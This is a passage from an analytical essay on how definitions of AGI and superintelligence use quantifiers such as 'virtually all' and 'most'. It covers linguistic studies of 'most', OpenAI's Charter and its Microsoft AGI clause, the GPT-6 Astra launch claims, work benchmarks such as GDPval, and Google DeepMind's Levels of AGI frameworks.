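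A definition can allow for noughts and crosses without a hedged quantifier, however. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 reference entry edited by Yudkowsky and others, keeps "all cognitive domains" but changes what a machine has to achieve in each. A superintelligence must be either "strongly superhuman" (better than all humans by a significant margin) or "optimal" (impossible to improve on). It can't beat a careful human at noughts and crosses, but it meets the definition there by playing perfectly.

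The 2025 book excludes the same game by limiting its formal definition to problems where there is room to improve substantially on human performance. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that even aliens with a billion more years of thinking could not beat humanity at the game, and that this limit applies only to "very tiny games".

The two repairs classify a machine differently if it surpasses everyone at everything else but sometimes blunders at noughts and crosses. Under the 2016 entry, it is not superintelligent, because it is neither strongly superhuman nor optimal at that game. Under the 2025 definition, the game is outside the domain, so the blunders don't disqualify it.

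The 2016 entry and the 2025 definition also differ on tasks that people already do almost perfectly. If the best human proofreaders catch 99.9 per cent of errors, a machine can hardly beat them by a significant margin. The 2016 entry then requires perfection, which is a very high bar for a real machine, while the 2025 definition excludes the task. The 2025 definition is therefore easier to satisfy, but someone must judge how much room for improvement each task has, which is difficult when no one has seen the task done better.

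The clause about room for improvement already excludes noughts and crosses, so "almost" in the 2025 definition must excuse something else. That leaves problems where a machine could do much better than people but doesn't, such as the hard scientific fields where the editor, in a note to Good's 1962 paper, expected humans to keep an advantage. The 2016 repair would not excuse these exceptions. A machine that loses to people in a difficult field is not playing optimally there, so it would fail the 2016 definition however trivial or strange the field might be.

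### Deciding when the definition is met

The main objection to near-universal wordings is that nobody can say exactly when a machine meets them. Suppose a machine fails at 30 of 1,000 equally weighted tasks. It qualifies if "virtually all" means 95 per cent and doesn't if it means 99 per cent. The definition gives no reason to prefer either number, and more testing won't help, because people who choose different numbers already agree about every result.

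The difference between the two thresholds could be small in practice if machines master the last tasks quickly. It could be large if those tasks are the hardest, because a machine might then stay at 97 per cent of tasks for years while people argued over what to call it. A company that has promised its investors superintelligence benefits from a low threshold, while a company facing a ban on it benefits from a high one. The 2025 Statement's phrase "essentially all cognitive tasks" could be disputed in the same way.

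Vague terms can still have clear cases. Under any reasonable reading, Deep Blue fails Bostrom's definition, and a machine that far surpassed everyone at everything except a handful of parlour games would meet it. Clear cases may be all an author needs to argue about what superintelligence might do to the world. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in a footnote on the definition of intelligence, where they write that when lightning has set the forest around you on fire, you can't save yourself by defining "fire" to include only man-made infernos.

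Their argument depends very little on the exact threshold. They claim that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, which is just as alarming whether the threshold is 95 or 99 per cent. They also say they don't know how capable an AI must be to start a chain of successors that ends in superintelligence, and that the first AI in that chain might not need to be smarter than a human. On this view, the danger could begin well before a machine meets any version of the definition.

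The comparison with fire helps less when someone has to act on the definition. An inspector who is allowed to shut down a superintelligent system, but not one that falls just short, has to classify the machine that fails at 30 tasks. Stating a percentage would settle that case only if the definition also included a list of tasks and their weights. Naming compulsory fields, as Bostrom did until 2003, is an easier improvement. If those fields include designing experiments, machine C isn't superintelligent whatever percentage "practically every" means, although the threshold itself remains undefined.

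## "Most economically valuable work": OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a weaker quantifier than "virtually all", but it looks more precise because its default threshold is one half.

One of the Charter's promises depends on its definition of AGI. OpenAI committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI therefore gave an explicit threshold of one half for the probability of AGI but wrote "most" for the amount of work. Linguists disagree about whether "most" also sets a threshold of one half.

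### More than half, or clearly more than half

In 2008, 50.7 per cent of the US population was female. Solt (2010), in *Vagueness in Quantity*, points out that "more than half of the U.S. population is female" is a natural way to report this, while "most of the U.S. population is female" sounds wrong. One explanation is that "most" has a stronger meaning than "more than half". Another is that the two mean the same thing, but listeners infer that a speaker who chose "most" had a larger share in mind.

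The two explanations can lead to different conclusions about a machine with a covered share of 0.52. If the larger share is only an inference, the machine meets the Charter's definition, and a company that announced AGI would be making a true but misleading claim. If the larger share is part of the meaning of "most", the announcement could be false.

Experiments with coloured dots favour the weaker meaning. In Hackl's *On the grammar and processing of proportional quantifiers* (2009), 20 students heard sentences such as "Most of the dots are blue" and "More than half of the dots are blue", then uncovered 10 to 12 dots on a screen, two or three at a time. True and false cases differed by a single dot, so with 11 dots the sentence was true if six were blue and false if five were. The students were about equally accurate with both kinds of sentence and took about the same time overall.

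Participants got through the early screens faster with "most" than with "more than half". Hackl's explanation is that people check "most" by tracking which colour has more dots so far, and "more than half" by comparing the number of blue dots with half the total. Talmina, Kochari and Szymanik repeated the study in *Quantifiers and verification strategies* and got results that differed in several respects. The claim about how people check the sentences is therefore less certain than the finding that they accept both in the same cases.

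Pietroski, Lidz and colleagues, in *The Meaning of 'Most'* (2009), showed 12 adults 360 displays of yellow and blue dots and asked each time whether most of the dots were yellow. Each display lasted a fifth of a second, too short for counting. In some displays the two colours stood in separate columns, so participants could quickly see which was longer. When these columns held ten yellow dots and nine blue ones, participants said that most were yellow in 94 per cent of trials, although the yellow share was under 53 per cent.

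Pietroski and colleagues accept that "most" often suggests significantly more than half in ordinary talk, but they treat this as an inference rather than part of the meaning. They also acknowledge that, with only two colours on the screen, participants could have answered the easier question of whether there were more yellow dots than blue ones.

Writers use "most" for larger shares than these experiments would suggest. Solt (2016), in *On measurement and quantification*, searched a large collection of American texts for cases where the writer also gave the exact percentage. Carcassi and Szymanik (2021), in *'Most' vs 'More Than Half'*, report that she found 54 such cases of "more than half", mainly for shares between 50 and 65 per cent, and 141 of "most", which they describe as spread fairly evenly from 50 to 100 per cent. Denić and Szymanik (2020), in *Are most and more than half truth-conditionally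 equivalent?*, instead describe "most" in the same data as very rare below 55 per cent and most common between 80 and 85. In both descriptions, "most" typically goes with larger shares than "more than half" does.

Denić and Szymanik tested where people draw the line by giving them exact percentages of imaginary things. Participants might read that 54 per cent of the birlers are enciad, then judge whether most of the birlers are enciad. The average threshold for "most" was 51.7 per cent in this experiment and 55.9 per cent in a second one with different sentences. For "more than half" it was 48.4 and 48.7 per cent, close to the 49 per cent that their method would give for someone who drew the line at exactly half. Thresholds also varied much more between people for "most" than for "more than half". Ramotowska and colleagues likewise found that the threshold for "most" differs from person to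 person in *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent* (2020).

Denić and Szymanik also tested negated sentences, because inferences of this kind usually disappear under negation. For example, "John ate a cookie or an apple" suggests that he didn't eat both, but nobody would think "John didn't eat a cookie or an apple" was true if he had eaten both. The average thresholds for "most" hardly changed under negation, at 51 and 54.8 per cent. Denić and Szymanik conclude that "most" means "more than *r*", where *r* depends on context but is at least one half.

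This result is not conclusive, because one of two statistical tests in the second experiment showed that negation did affect the gap between "most" and "more than half". Szymanik has also argued the opposite case with Carcassi, using a computer model in which the two expressions mean exactly the same but listeners still interpret them differently. A listener who hears "more than half" expects that the speaker would have said "more than two thirds" or "more than three quarters" if the share were larger, and so guesses a share near one half. "Most" has no such close alternatives, so the listener guesses a share near 75 per cent, midway between half and all.

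Negation matters in disputes about AGI because a critic who says OpenAI has not built AGI is denying a claim about "most" work. If the covered share is 0.52 and "most" means "more than half", the critic is wrong. On Denić and Szymanik's account, the critic could be right, for example if *r* is 0.6 in that context.

Nearly everyone would count 80 per cent as "most", so the disagreement affects only machines whose share of the work is not far above half. How work is measured can make a much larger difference.

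### Measuring work

"Dot" is a count noun and "work" is a mass noun, like "water". Counting work requires first choosing a unit, just as measuring the water in a bucket requires a unit such as litres or kilograms. Pietroski and colleagues set mass nouns aside in their study.

Solt argues that "most", unlike "more than half", can be used without a number. It's natural to talk about "most beliefs, worries and memories", but odd to talk about "more than half of" them. She compares this with weighing rocks. A balance shows which of two rocks is heavier without giving either weight, but you need numbers to tell whether one weighs more than half as much as the other. This may be why "most economically valuable work" sounds clear although nobody knows how much economically valuable work there is. A reader imagines the work that machines do better beside the rest and asks which is bigger.

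But a balance compares rocks by weight, and there is no single respect in which one pile of work is bigger than another. The pile that takes more hours may earn less in wages. At least four measures are possible:

| Measure | What counts equally | What gets more weight | What gets little or no weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | each task on a list | occupations that the list divides finely | occupations that the list treats as one or two tasks |
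| Hours | each hour that people work | jobs that employ many people, even at low pay | highly paid jobs that employ few people |
| Wages | each dollar of pay | highly paid jobs | unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children |
| Value added | each dollar by which a firm's sales exceed its purchases from other firms | work with costly equipment or valuable resources | unpaid work, and work in firms with thin margins |

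The words "economically valuable" suggest measuring work by wages or value added, since the other two measures ignore price. But wages also reflect bargaining power and where people live. A barber in Zurich earns far more than one in Dhaka for much the same haircut. Value added includes the return on land and machinery, so it would credit the crew of an oil platform with much of the value of the oil. Both measures leave out unpaid childcare, which has economic value, since some families pay nannies to do the same work.

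Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that the phrase contains "a value judgement". In her view, what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation, institutions and what societies choose to reward. The same machine could therefore meet the definition in one country but not another, or start to meet it after a change in the minimum wage, with no change in its abilities.

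### Physical work

Taken literally, the Charter's definition includes physical work such as laying bricks, cleaning hotel rooms and lifting patients, whereas Good's definition and Google DeepMind's levels are restricted to thinking. Software alone can't lay bricks, so it could outperform people at all office work and still fall short of "most" if physical work makes up at least half of all economically valuable work.

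Whether software alone could meet the Charter's definition depends on how "most" is measured. Many physical jobs pay less than office jobs, so physical work makes up a larger share of hours than of wages. It also matters whether the measure counts whole jobs or individual tasks. A nurse writes notes, interprets symptoms and turns patients over in bed. Software alone can't outperform nurses at the whole job, but it can outperform them at some of these tasks.

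### The work of 2018 or the work of today

The Charter doesn't specify when the work must be economically valuable. The phrase could cover work that was valuable in 2018, when OpenAI published the Charter, or work that is valuable when someone applies the definition.

Farming shows how much the choice of date can matter. Around 1800, most American workers farmed, and machines now do much of that work better than people can by hand. Farm machinery alone would cover a large part of all work on a list fixed in 1800, but it covers very little of today's work, because farming now employs under 2 per cent of American workers.

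If the list of work is updated over time, the definition can become harder to meet as machines improve. Suppose machines outperform people at work that accounts for 60 per cent of all spending on labour, and competition then cuts the price of that work by nine tenths while its volume stays the same. Of every 100 units originally spent, 46 remain, and this work accounts for 6 of them, or about 13 per cent. The machines are as capable as before, but they no longer outperform people at "most" of the work by value. If customers bought much more of the work because it was cheaper, its share could instead hold steady or rise.

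Weighting a moving list by human hours causes a worse problem. When machines take over a task completely, people stop spending hours on it, so its weight falls to zero. The remaining weight is on work that people still do, often because machines can't do it as well, so a machine could replace nearly everyone and never reach one half on this measure.

A fixed list avoids both problems but becomes less relevant each year. It omits kinds of jobs created since 2018, and a machine could meet the definition by excelling at work that is no longer in demand.

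The grammar slightly favours a list of work that changes over time. *Distributive MOST*, a study of words for "most" in several languages, finds that English "most" combines with a bare mass noun only when the noun is generic. For example, "most water is salty" is about water in general rather than the water in a particular place. Similarly, "most economically valuable work" seems to refer to work in general rather than the work that existed in 2018. But OpenAI was writing a mission statement and probably did not choose the phrase with this in mind.

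### "Highly autonomous systems"

The Charter also requires that systems be "highly autonomous" but sets no threshold for this. The phrase could mean that a system works for a long time without help, notices and corrects its own mistakes, or chooses what to work on. Most human employees wouldn't meet that last requirement, because managers assign their tasks. A fair standard might be that the system needs no more supervision than a competent person in the same job.

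A system's autonomy can be limited by its developer as well as by a lack of ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, says that when a user doesn't reply, Astra makes sensible assumptions about routine gaps but waits for input on consequential decisions. A careful employee would do the same, so it would be strange to count this against Astra's autonomy. However, the Charter doesn't specify whether its autonomy condition is about what a system can do or what its developer lets it do.

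The plural "systems" creates a scope ambiguity. The definition could require a single system that outperforms people at most work, or it could require only that some system outperforms people at each of most kinds of work, even if the system is different each time. A thousand narrow programs could satisfy the second reading without any of them being general. OpenAI surely intended the first, since it was defining artificial *general* intelligence.

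### The Microsoft agreement

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Simon Willison (2026) traces the arrangement through OpenAI's public statements in his blog post *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. He notes that such an agreement needs a more concrete test for AGI than the Charter provides.

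OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in how to read the Charter. OpenAI would have gained from a reading in which "most" meant 51 per cent and excluded physical work, while Microsoft would have gained from one in which it meant 80 per cent and included physical work.

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a financial test for AGI. By Willison's account of the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. In documents it gave investors, OpenAI put those profits at about $100 billion.

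This test replaced the quantifier with a sum of money, which is much easier to check but measures something different. A narrow system could pass, since one very successful program for placing advertisements might earn $100 billion over the years without doing any other kind of work. A machine that outperformed people at every job could fail if rivals sold equally good machines and competition removed the profit. The sum is also only about a thousandth of the world's annual economic output, so reaching it would show very little about "most" work.

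The phrase "able to generate" is also open to dispute. OpenAI could have claimed that a system had this ability before it had generated the profits, and Microsoft could have asked to see the profits first.

In October 2025 the companies added a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. A panel can apply a vague definition, as juries do with "reasonable", but its membership could then matter as much as the wording. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

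The dependence on AGI ended two months later. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and the technology site The Verge both take it to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in force.

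The two companies had tried a profit figure and a panel before settling on fixed dates. OpenAI gave flexibility and certainty as its reasons for the change, though there may have been others. Fixed dates do provide certainty, because neither company can now gain or lose these payments by arguing about whether a model is AGI.

### The "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, four months after the amendment, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He thought people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival.

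In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Fortune, 2026), Emily Forlini reports Brockman's view that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, though he had once expected one big moment. The Charter's definition is only partly compatible with this view. The share of work covered may rise gradually for years, but it must still pass the threshold on some date, even if nobody can identify it.

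Neither Axios nor Fortune quotes Brockman on whether Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. He emphasised its ability to operate a computer, including filling in forms and working through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed". That is relevant to much office work, but speed at using software doesn't show that the results are better than a professional's, and it has little bearing on jobs done away from a computer.

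Fortune also changed the definition. Forlini writes that OpenAI "once defined AGI" as an automated system that can do "all economically valuable work" as well as or better than people, but the Charter's wording is "most". "All" is a stricter standard, because one valuable job that Astra does worse than people would refute Brockman's claim, while under "most" he could concede thousands of them. The paraphrase is more lenient about performance, because a system only has to match people, while the Charter requires it to outperform them.

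A similar difference affects one of the best-known objections. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had "matched all human cognitive capabilities". He said he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good objection to a claim about "all" capabilities, but not to the claim that Astra meets the Charter's definition, because a machine could fail at many things that children find easy and still do most paid work better than adults. To refute the Charter claim, Walsh would need failures covering about half of economically valuable work.

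Johnson's objection does apply to the Charter. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge it by. OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with what tools. If she is right, nobody has shown that Brockman's claim is true, but it would also be hard to show that it is false. Her argument is therefore a better reason to suspend judgement than to conclude that Astra falls short.

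Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, though he also said that it was "sort of" here, or close. Walsh agreed that AGI was a marketing term but suggested that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived. These commercial interests are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the word.

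### Tests of paid work

The most relevant evidence would come from comparing machines with professionals on real work. OpenAI has its own test of this kind, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the launch materials gave no GDPval score for Astra, and describes the omission as odd for a company whose definition of AGI is about economically valuable work.

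OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, including lawyers, nurses and software developers. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48 per cent of comparisons. By December 2025 OpenAI was reporting about 71 per cent for its GPT-5.2.

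A score above 50 per cent on GDPval doesn't show that a model has met the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work". Workers in the benchmark's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a quarter of US wages. Even a model that won every comparison would have shown its superiority only at the written and digital tasks within those occupations. OpenAI chose occupations that involve mostly digital work, so the sample can't show how a model would do at the rest.

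The score also doesn't measure the share of tasks on which a model outperforms professionals, even within the sample. Ignoring ties, a model that always wins on 40 per cent of tasks and wins a third of the time on the rest scores 60 per cent, but it outperforms professionals on only 40 per cent of the tasks, which is not "most". A model that wins 60 per cent of the time on every task would get the same score and would outperform professionals, on average, on all of them.

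Scale AI, a data company, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, introduced the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects.

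These results came out within weeks of each other, so progress in AI can't explain much of the gap between 48 and 2.5 per cent. The freelance projects were longer and often required files that text models handled badly at the time, such as 3D models and video. In a GDPval task, the model receives the relevant material and has to produce one document or a few, which is easier than completing a project to a standard a client would pay for. Both samples consist of paid work, but the two scores give very different impressions of how close machines were to "most".

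The Remote Labor Index is no more representative of the whole economy than GDPval. Freelancers who sell their work online do far more design and animation than workers in general, and almost no teaching, sales or patient care. Freelancers also received the index's projects as self-contained jobs, whereas much ordinary work consists of dealing with colleagues and deciding what needs to be done.

The launch figures for both tests are about a year older than Astra, so they can't show what it can do. OpenAI's announcement reports other tests of professional and computer-based work. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, against 18.1 per cent for the company's previous model, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam. The announcement gives no human score for either test, so these results don't show whether Astra is better or worse than the people who do such work.

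A proper test of Brockman's claim would sample work from the whole economy, including physical jobs, and weight it by hours, wages or value added. The testers would need to compare Astra with people on each kind of work and record how much supervision Astra needed. They would also have to choose the weighting before seeing the results, because otherwise a company could pick whichever one put its model above one half.

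## "A wide range of tasks": DeepMind's Levels of AGI

OpenAI's Charter sets a single threshold for AGI, while the framework Morris and colleagues wrote for Google DeepMind in 2023 sets several, much as engineers grade self-driving cars from driver assistance to full automation. The framework grades AI systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

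| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | the grammar checker Grammarly | none |
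| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | none |

Level 0 is for software without AI, such as a calculator. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the first version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is at the top of the narrow column because it does one task better than the world's best scientists. A general system at the same level would be an artificial superintelligence.

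### Percentiles among people who have the skill

From the Competent level upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a machine's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

This rule can greatly change a machine's rating. Suppose one adult in ten can do bookkeeping, and a machine does it better than all the adults who can't but only a tenth of those who can. Out of every 100 adults, the machine outperforms the 90 who can't do bookkeeping and one of the ten who can, so it is at the 91st percentile of all adults. Among bookkeepers it is at the 10th percentile, far below Competent.

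More generally, suppose a share *s* of adults has the skill, and a machine beats everyone who lacks it and a fraction *p* of those who have it. Its percentile among all adults, written as a fraction, is (1 − *s*) + *sp*. If 1 per cent of adults have the skill, the machine can reach the 99th percentile of all adults while doing worse than every skilled adult. Restricting the comparison to skilled adults matters much less at the Superhuman level, since a machine that beats all of them will normally beat unskilled adults too.

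Morris and colleagues don't always follow their own rule. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than "most people are able to draw". That comparison includes people who can't draw, and it shows only that DALL-E 2 is above the median. An Expert rating would need evidence that it beats 90 per cent of people who can draw.

### How many tasks a general system must do

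The framework's main table describes a general system as one that covers a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". (Metacognitive tasks involve monitoring and directing one's own thinking.) The text beneath the table instead requires a Competent AGI to reach the 50th percentile on "most cognitive tasks".

Neither wording implies the other, because a wide range of tasks can still be a small share of all tasks. The table also requires the ability to learn new skills. A machine that reached the 50th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks without being able to learn anything new would therefore meet the definition in the text but not the one in the table.

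Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities "key prerequisites" for generality when they set out their principles. Later, however, they leave open whether a system must always be able to do certain tasks, such as metacognitive ones.

*Levels of AGI* also leaves open what share of tasks is required. It mentions a rule such as "at least 90% of an AGI benchmark" but does not commit to any number. It suggests the share will be "very high" but probably below 100 per cent, because individual people are also weak at some tasks and still count as generally intelligent. "Very high" is much closer to Bostrom's "virtually all" than to "most".

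Yet the same discussion suggests both a lower and a higher threshold. Morris and colleagues say that, for practical purposes, testers can credit a system with a level of generality if it passes "the majority" of a suitable benchmark, including tasks the testers add. They also say that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level, which, taken literally, comes close to requiring "all".

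The threshold chosen for "most" can move a machine by two levels. A machine might reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 80 per cent of tasks, the 90th on 55 per cent and the 99th on 20 per cent. If "most" means more than half, this machine is an Expert AGI. If the threshold is 75 per cent, it is only Competent, and if the threshold is 90 per cent, it falls below Competent.

Morris and colleagues also say that no one can list everything a general intelligence could do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. They think any failures that never come to light would eventually be too specialised to matter in practice. This is a sensible answer to the difficulty of confirming a claim about "all" tasks.

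But a living benchmark needs a rule for choosing the new tasks. If a machine passes 900 of 1,000 tasks and testers then add 1,000 that they know it fails, its pass rate drops from 90 to 45 per cent, although its abilities haven't changed. Morris and colleagues recognise that people would need a way of agreeing on new tasks, but don't propose one.

### The quantifier in "artificial superintelligence"

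The phrase "100% of humans" refers to people, but readers can easily mistake it for a claim about tasks. Morris and colleagues write that a superintelligence would do "a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match". For every level, they also require a minimum performance over "most" tasks, so even the stricter of their two wordings requires no more than "most". If "most" means more than half, a machine could qualify as a superintelligence while being hopeless at nearly half of all tasks, which Bostrom's "virtually all" would rule out.

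The framework also raises the possibility of abilities that no human has, such as talking to animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. A machine with these abilities would outperform everyone at them, so putting them on the task list would make "most" easier to reach. If a machine beats everyone at 40 of 100 human tasks, its share is 40 per cent. Adding 30 non-human tasks that it can do raises its share to 70 out of 130, or about 54 per cent, even though it hasn't improved at anything people do.

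*From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a superintelligence to exceed large groups of human experts on "virtually all tasks and domains of human activity". It describes this as similar to the top level of the 2023 framework, except that the machine has to beat groups rather than individuals. The later definition also requires a greater number of tasks, replacing "a wide range" or "most" with "virtually all".

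### Where the Charter and the models of 2023 fit

Morris and colleagues place several earlier definitions on their scale. Two researchers had argued that the language models of 2023 were already AGI because they were so general. Their idea of AGI corresponds to the Emerging level. Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, is among those that best match Competent AGI.

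"Levels of AGI" says that OpenAI's Charter fits Exceptional AGI better, which would mean the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but it doesn't explain why. The quantifier can't be the reason, because both the Charter and the paper's own definition use "most". The classification must depend on reading "outperform humans" as outperforming nearly everyone who is good at the work. If it means outperforming a typical worker, the Charter's standard is closer to Competent.

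The difference affects what would count as evidence. If, in most kinds of work, a model won just over half of its comparisons with randomly chosen professionals, there would be a good case for calling it Competent but none for calling it Exceptional, which requires beating 99 professionals out of 100.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and those that depend on factual accuracy. They rated the models Emerging AGI overall. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the rating is now a historical record of how Morris and colleagues applied "most". According to figures that DeepMind researchers published in January 2026, for example, mathematics had become one of the strengths of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

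### From most tasks to all ten faculties

Those figures come from *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on uneven ability profiles that also reinterprets the 2023 levels. It treats a system's level as a "floor", with stronger abilities rising above it as spikes, and at one point describes AGI as a floor "across all skills". A floor is a minimum, so this is a claim about "all". A system's worst tasks determine its level, whereas under "most" they have no effect on it.

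Two months later, Burnell and colleagues published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI, also at Google DeepMind and with several of the same authors. They divide cognition into ten faculties:

- Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning.
- Two combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

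They propose giving AI systems and people the same tests for each faculty, under the same conditions and with the same tools. The participants would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty.

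Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the median on one or more of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in at least some real situations. One above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

| | 2023 framework | 2026 framework |
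|---|---|---|
| Quantifier | "most" (or "a wide range") | "all ten" |
| What it counts | cognitive tasks | cognitive faculties |
| Reference group | adults who have the relevant skill | a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education |
| Performance levels | 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, then 100% of humans | median and 99th percentile |
| Physical ability | not required | motor control is one part of generation |

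Burnell and colleagues present the profiles as examples and don't say that either of the stronger ones is AGI. But they say that a system behind humans on one or more faculties "cannot match the generality of human intelligence", so a system must at least equal humans on all ten to match that generality.

The new reference group is less skilled but still educated. Burnell and colleagues wanted it to cover a wide range of people, but also to reflect the knowledge and abilities that usually develop fully only in adulthood and through formal education. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues use a similar standard, well-educated individuals, and explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all such people.

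### Passing one framework and failing the other

The stricter quantifier and the easier reference group have opposite effects on how hard the standard is to meet. A machine could be at the 70th percentile of skilled adults on 80 per cent of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, but do the remaining tasks, which depend on sight and hearing, so badly that it is below the median on perception. It can be a Competent AGI under the 2023 wording "most", but it does not meet the requirement to match people on all ten faculties.

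A second machine scores at the 60th percentile of the general sample on every faculty, so it reasons, remembers and plans a little better than a typical adult. Suppose most of the tasks on the 2023 list are things people train for, such as translating contracts or reading X-rays, and the machine does them worse than most trained people. It then passes the median test on all ten faculties but is not a Competent AGI.

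How often the second case would arise depends on the tests. Training matters a great deal for reading X-rays, but presumably much less for a test of attention. The 2026 tests are meant to isolate basic abilities, so the gap between skilled adults and the general sample should be smaller than it was for bookkeeping. The gap could still be large for memory, which includes legal, medical and financial knowledge in this framework.

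### Above the median on everything

Most people would not score above the median on all ten faculties, though this standard may sound like a description of an average person. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty, so if the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. But people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, the proportion rises to one in eleven.

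Burnell and colleagues say that a system with this profile can match "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the half the system beats on memory may differ from the half it beats on reasoning. With the same correlation of 0.5, a system just above the median on every faculty would beat only about one person in eleven on all ten.

The 99th-percentile profile is much less sensitive to this problem. At most 1 per cent of the sample beats the system on any given faculty, so at most 10 per cent can beat it on at least one of the ten. The system therefore matches or beats at least 90 per cent of the sample on all ten, however the faculties are related.

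### What an average can hide

Each faculty covers many tasks, so testers have to combine the results into one score. According to Burnell and colleagues, the simplest approach is to aggregate all the results within a faculty. A high score on one task can then make up for a failure on another, so good scores on "all ten" faculties don't guarantee good performance on every task.

Morris, Altman and colleagues illustrate their method with real figures, though they do not endorse the tests used. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with people on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In mathematics it scored 13.2 points against a human average of 6.24, or 1.99 standard deviations above average. On the puzzles it scored 41 per cent against 64.2 per cent for people, or 1.02 standard deviations below average. The two results average 0.49 standard deviations above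 the human average, so a single score would show a model that is better than people and hide its much worse performance on the puzzles.

The human averages come from different groups, since the paper treats the mathematics competitors as experts. The model would presumably have an even bigger advantage in mathematics over ordinary adults, which would make its failure even harder to see in the average. The model's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests.

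The 2026 framework could hide failures in the same way. Its memory faculty has five main parts: knowledge of facts, memory for events, memory for how to do things, remembering to carry out plans, and forgetting what is out of date. Suppose a machine scores 3 standard deviations above the human average on facts and 0.6 below it on each of the other four. Its mean score is 0.12 above, so it counts as better than a typical person at memory despite being worse on four of the five parts.

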